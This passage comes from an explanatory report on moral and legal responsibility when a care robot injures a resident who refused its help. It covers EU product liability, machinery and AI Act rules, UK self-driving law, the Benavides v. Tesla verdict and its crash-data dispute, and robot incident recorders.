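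| Care assistant | Little, if her training presented the robot as safe | Whether to go herself, if she had time | She can apologise but can't explain the grip |
| Robot | At most, the likely result of a movement | Nothing about its own design | No |

The robot is the easiest to rule out. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* explains that holding someone responsible makes sense only if they can understand what is demanded of them and respond appropriately. A robot with a language model could apologize fluently, but it would have nothing to lose and could not give the resident anything she is due.

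The developer's share of the blame depends partly on its warnings. A robot maker that ignored Google's warning against using ER 2 for safety-critical work, for example, would take on much of the blame. The warning would do less to excuse the developer if it knew a customer was building care robots and sold to that customer anyway.

### Whether the deployer should come first

Of the five candidates, the care home is the strongest for primary responsibility. It chose to expose the resident to the robot, and it benefits if the robot saves on wages. Unlike either company, it knows that her skin is fragile. It can also stop using the robot tomorrow. Holding the care home responsible also lets the resident complain without first working out whether the fault was in the model, the hand or the rota.

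The argument against blaming the care home is that it may understand very little about the machine. A small home can't inspect a neural network or test the robot with thousands of staged refusals, so it has to rely on the maker's claims. If a software update makes every robot of that model worse at detecting refusals, hundreds of homes could have the same accident, and only the maker or developer could find the cause. Blaming each home would then create a moral crumple zone at the level of organisations. It could also discourage homes from using robots that would prevent worse injuries caused by overworked staff.

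These objections are good reasons not to give the home all the blame, but they don't excuse it from answering to the resident first. It can owe the resident an explanation, an apology and a change in how it uses the robot even if someone else made the worst mistake. Blame should then depend on what each party did. The home deserves most of the blame if it sent the robot in alone against the maker's instructions, and the maker does if it knew about the faulty update and kept quiet. The care assistant deserves a substantial share only if she did something like ordering the robot to carry on after she had heard the resident refuse.

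Sometimes everyone may still have taken reasonable care, and nobody is to blame. But that excuse should not last long for any one fault. Once the home has seen the bruise and told the maker, both can foresee another, and they are to blame for it if they leave the robot as it is.

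## Who is legally liable and what the records must show

The resident may be entitled to compensation even if nobody deserves blame for her injury, because courts can order a company to pay for harm without deciding that anyone behaved badly. Whether she is paid may depend on what she can prove about the machine's internal workings.

### Three kinds of claim

Fault liability, which British and American lawyers call negligence, makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. A deployer such as a care home can also be liable for breaking its own duties under care law or its contract with the resident.

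| Claim | Usual defendant | What she must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Anyone who was careless | Carelessness, an injury and a causal link | A home that followed the manual may not have been careless |
| Strict product liability | The maker of the robot or of a component | A defect, an injury and a causal link | The evidence is inside the machine |
| Breach of a deployer's duty | The care home | That the home owed her the duty and broke it, and usually that this injured her | The duty may assume a human carer |

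### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's strict liability law dates from 1985, and lawyers were unsure whether it covered software. Its replacement is the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. The directive treats software as a product, even if it runs on a remote server, and its developer as a manufacturer. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, also titled *Liability for defective products*. A robot sold in November 2026 therefore stays under the old law unless a later update changes it enough to count as a new product.

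Under the directive, anyone injured by a defective product can claim, so the resident can claim without having bought or chosen the robot. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and any ability the product has to keep learning. A warning can't make a defective product safe, so printing "may not detect refusals" in the manual does little to protect the manufacturer. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, although Matthias thought it unfair to blame manufacturers for behaviour they couldn't predict.

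The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Several rules make this easier:

1. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form if necessary.
2. The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. A robot without the logging that the law requires falls into the last group.
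3. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
4. If proof is still excessively difficult, for example because she would have to explain how a neural network works, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, although countries may remove this defence for some products. A manufacturer can normally also argue that the defect arose after the sale, but not if software under its control caused it. This exception matters for fleets of robots because a faulty update like Waymo's could make thousands defective at once.

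If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer, which is useful because most humanoids come from China. The care home is not normally liable under the directive, but it could become liable if it substantially altered a robot, for instance by adapting a laundry robot to lift residents.

The European Commission proposed a companion law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered claims against the home itself. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's law therefore still determines how a resident proves that a care home was careless.

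### Machinery and the AI Act

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, sets safety requirements that a robot must meet before it is sold. A machine with some autonomy and "self-evolving" behaviour must, among other things, respond to people appropriately, for example through words or gestures, and tell its operators, meaning the people who run, clean or repair it, what it is about to do and why. In a care home, this requirement to explain covers the care assistant who runs the robot but not the resident whose arm it is about to take.

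Such machines must also be able to record data about their safety-related decisions. That data must remain available for a year, and records of safety-software versions for five years. Under the regulation, both may be used only to show national authorities that the machine complies. An injured person's lawyer would presumably argue that a court can still order their disclosure, but that argument may fail. Whether a model that stopped learning before delivery is "self-evolving" is also debatable.

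The AI Act has duties that fit the resident's case better. The provider of a high-risk AI system must build it so that it logs events automatically and a human can oversee and stop it. The deployer must assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

These duties will not apply to most care robots. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved machinery from one list of product laws to another (official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If an AI system is high-risk because of its safety role in a machine, only a few of the Act's articles now apply to it, mainly those on classification, real-world testing and changes to other laws. The articles on logging, human oversight and deployers do not apply.

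The amendment was meant to simplify the rules. According to Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Shortly before the amendment passed, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expected an equivalent level of health and safety protection to remain. It also expected manufacturers to rely on standards developed for the AI Act until machinery has its own.

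It is sensible to spare makers two overlapping assessments, but the Machinery Regulation covers the companies that make, import and sell machines. It can't replace the duties the AI Act would have put on the care home, such as having a trained person in charge of oversight.

Some robots will still come under the Act. From 2 December 2027, its duties apply to a separate list of sensitive uses, including remote face recognition, emotion recognition and several police uses. These duties could cover a patrol robot that identifies people by their faces, or a care robot that infers fear from a resident's voice, although the amended text is unclear about systems that are also a safety part of a machine. Medical devices remain on the original list of products. If a care robot is a medical device that needs outside assessment, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

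The amendment also lets countries allow tests of AI-enabled machines in real conditions before they go on sale. The Act's rules for such tests generally require the informed consent of the people involved, who can withdraw at any time. A resident would therefore have a right to refuse the robot during a trial, but none of these product rules gives her that right once it is on sale.

### Britain names one answerable company

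The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company, probably the manufacturer or software developer, to become a car's "authorised self-driving entity" before the car may legally drive itself. The company answers to the regulator for how the car drives, and naming it in advance avoids a search among many defendants. If the car jumps a red light while driving itself, the person in the driver's seat commits no offence. She must still insure the car and take over if it issues a valid request. If nobody in the car has that role, a licensed operator oversees the journey.

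A separate Act, passed in 2018, covers compensation. The insurer pays the victim of a crash that a self-driving car causes, without the victim having to prove a defect, then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The 2024 Act also makes it a crime for the company to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information, and provides for inspectors to investigate incidents without assigning blame. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so courts have not yet tested it.

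A similar law for care robots would help protect the care assistant from becoming a moral crumple zone, but it would be harder to write. Self-driving cars have to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the authorities have decades of accident records to compare them with. There are no comparable records of how often a careful carer misreads a refusal.

### Benavides v. Tesla

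American courts usually leave the division of fault to a jury. In the best-known recent case, the person supervising the machine wasn't watching. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

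In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver, McGee, responsible for the rest. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that a reckless driver deserved all the blame. The victims' lawyers argued that the car was defective and that Tesla had misled drivers about its safety. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the judge's pretrial ruling mentioned a 2016 Tesla advertisement whose caption said the person in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons".

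Under the European directive, a third party's carelessness doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim. If a court had found the car defective, Tesla could have had to pay the full $129 million and could then have tried to recover some of it from McGee. But European courts rarely award punitive damages, which made up most of the American total, and their awards for injury are usually much smaller.

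Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the appeal in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), objecting to what it calls a duty to adopt non-standard features. On 9 November, Tesla was still asking the appeal court to throw out the verdict, Curley reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026), so the division of fault may not stand. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March, according to Electrek.

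Laws about particular kinds of robot tend to cover permission to use them rather than compensation for harm. A 2021 California law, for example, requires police forces to get their local government's approval for remote-controlled ground robots, which is why San Francisco's supervisors had to vote on the city police's robots.

### The missing crash data

The Benavides trial also shows why it matters who holds the records. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car sent a "collision snapshot" to Tesla's servers straight after the crash and then marked its own copy for deletion. For years Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it didn't have the data. In 2024 the lawyers obtained the car's computer from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker, who took only minutes to find the snapshot in a copy of the computer's contents. Tesla then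 acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along. Bloom found insufficient evidence that the company had withheld the data deliberately, but ordered it to pay the cost of recovering the data.

The snapshot showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, and had planned a path straight through them. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla's lawyer used the data to argue that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the victims' lawyers used it to argue that the car had failed to warn the driver. Without the snapshot, the jury would have had to guess what the car had detected.

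### What a usable record contains

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box". Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store sensor readings and data about the robot's internal state, including its decisions. They and their colleagues later drafted an open standard for such a recorder in social robots. Winfield's group also proposed staging robot accidents with volunteers so that investigators could find out, before anyone was really hurt, which data they lacked.

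For the resident's case, a useful recorder would need to store at least this:

| Data | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Sound, images and force readings | Whether she said no, and when she pulled away |
| The instruction | Who sent the robot, and in what words |
| Versions of the models, prompts and rules | Whether an update had changed how it handled refusals |
| Options the planner considered | Whether letting go was one of them |
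| Results of each rule check | Whether a check failed, passed or was undecided |
| Motor commands and actual movements | How hard and how long it held her |
| Human inputs | Whether anyone approved the grip, pressed stop or overrode a warning |

All of these records need timestamps from the same clock. If the microphone's clock is two seconds behind the hand's, nobody can establish whether the robot tightened its grip before or after the person refused.

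Recording everything from four cameras at 5 megabits per second each would produce about 216 gigabytes of video of people's bedrooms a day. A robot could instead keep overwriting its recent video and save only the 90 seconds around each contact, which comes to 225 megabytes. Contact should trigger the saving, because a recorder triggered by detected refusals would save nothing when the robot missed one. New cars in the EU already carry event data recorders that store data from the few seconds around a crash. A bedroom recorder would raise more serious privacy problems, so the resident should know what it stores and who can see it.

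A copy of the robot's records should also go to someone other than the maker and the care home. Cruise had full video of its robotaxi dragging a woman but gave regulators an incomplete account. An independent body could hold an encrypted copy and release it only to an investigator, a court or the resident.

### Asking the robot

A robot that runs on a language model can also give its own account of what it did. Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, in *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, explain that a robot cannot testify because it is not a legal person, but a court might accept its account as another way of presenting its stored data. They advise investigators not to take these accounts at face value. A model's later explanation may not match the process that led to its action, and a judge who knows little about AI may give it more weight than a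 human witness. The court should listen to the recording if the robot's account is that the resident agreed but she says she refused.

Challenging machine evidence usually takes an expert, and the people who know the model best may work for the company the resident is suing. In Britain, the common law also presumes that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. More than 900 sub-postmasters were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting software, partly because they couldn't show what was wrong with it.

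Human witnesses can also give unclear accounts of what a robot did. Investigators told Salvini and colleagues that people describe social robots as if they were alive, for example as shy, whereas nobody would expect a flight crew to call its control system "a bit aggressive". If a witness says that a robot "got angry", the investigator needs to ask what it physically did, such as how it moved its arm.

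The public seems to want machines to keep records. Salvini and colleagues cite a survey about an imaginary case in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl, Molly, when nobody else is around. Of the respondents, 73% expected the law to ban driving software that couldn't produce a record of what had happened. But investigators can rarely explain an accident from data alone. In aviation, they combine the recorder's contents with interviews, maintenance history and working conditions. In the care home, they would also need the staff rota, which could explain why the assistant sent the robot by itself.

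### The resident's claim, from injury to proof

Suppose the care home is in Germany, the maker placed its robot on the market in March 2027, and the struggle broke the resident's wrist as well as bruising her forearm.

1. Injury. A doctor examines her the same day and photographs the marks. German courts may award nothing for the pain of a trivial injury, so the bruise alone might not be worth a claim. The fracture is.
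2. Defendants. She can sue the robot's maker, the developer of its planning model as the maker of a component, and the care home under their contract. If both manufacturers are liable, she can claim the full amount from either. Nothing in their contracts with each other can limit her claim.
3. Disclosure. Her account, the doctor's report and the care assistant's statement make the claim against the maker plausible, so the court orders the maker to produce the robot's records.
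4. Defect. Suppose they show that the microphone picked up a clear "no" and that the hand held on for another six seconds. The maker replies that the force never exceeded the limit in the safety standard. That is relevant but shouldn't be decisive, because people can reasonably expect a care robot to let go, and it is foreseeable that a frightened person will pull. If the maker fails to produce the records, the court presumes a defect.
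5. Causation. A broken wrist is a typical result of gripping an arm while its owner pulls away, so the court can presume the link. The maker can try to rebut this with evidence that she broke it in a fall that morning.
6. Defences. The maker would struggle to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, since researchers had already published evidence that robots can miss refusals. The developer has a better defence if it can prove that the fault lay in the robot's design, for instance because the maker had left out a separate check on the grip. A court could reduce her compensation if the injury was partly her own fault, but pulling away from an unwanted grip is hardly a fault.

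Her claim against the home may be easier. In German contract law, once she has shown that the home broke its duty to protect her, the home must prove it wasn't at fault. German courts have also shifted the burden of proof when a patient fell while staff were helping her to move, because the staff should have had that risk fully under control. A court might well extend this to a robot the home used for the same job. The home could then defend itself with its tests, its training records and the maker's assurances, and may win if these are good enough.

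She has three years to sue the manufacturers, starting from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue. But the Machinery Regulation requires data about the robot's safety-related decisions to be kept for only one year. So she should write to the maker and the home as soon as possible, asking them to preserve everything.

### Harms without an injury

If the robot had held her for a minute and left no mark, the claim against the manufacturers would fail at the first step. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data files. It states that privacy violations and discrimination don't by themselves create liability. Other laws may apply:

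| Harm | Example | Law that might apply | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humiliation | A robot undresses a resident with the door open | Personality rights in Germany, the care contract, data protection if it filmed her | German courts award money only for serious violations |
| Wrongful exclusion | A robot at a door mistakes a visitor for a banned person | Data protection, equality law | A guard may have nodded the decision through |
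| Unequal treatment | A robot gives some residents less time to answer | Equality law | The pattern appears only across many encounters |
| Brief detention | A patrol robot corners a man until a guard arrives | False imprisonment in England, human rights law if police used the robot | It may be unclear whether anyone intended to confine him |

EU data protection law gives people a right to human review of some fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Being turned away from a hospital would probably qualify, but being turned away from a shop might not. If a guard approved the decision, even without much thought, the company may argue that it wasn't fully automated.

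A person confined by a robot could claim false imprisonment without proving any injury, but the confinement has to be complete. In *Bird v Jones* (1845), an English court held that blocking a man's way across a bridge was not imprisonment, because he could still turn back. A security robot that only blocks the pavement would therefore not be imprisoning anyone. Carelessness is not normally enough, so someone trapped by a robot because of a software error might have no claim for false imprisonment.

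Equality law makes discrimination easier to prove. In the EU, once someone presents facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to show that there was none. EU law on services covers discrimination by race and sex, and some countries, including Germany, add age and disability for certain contracts. But a resident is unlikely to know that the robot gives her neighbour longer to answer, and the compensation would seldom cover the cost of comparing many residents' records.

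A public body could do this more easily, because the AI Act allows national equality bodies to obtain documentation that it requires companies to keep. If a care robot is exempt as machinery, there may be no such documentation.
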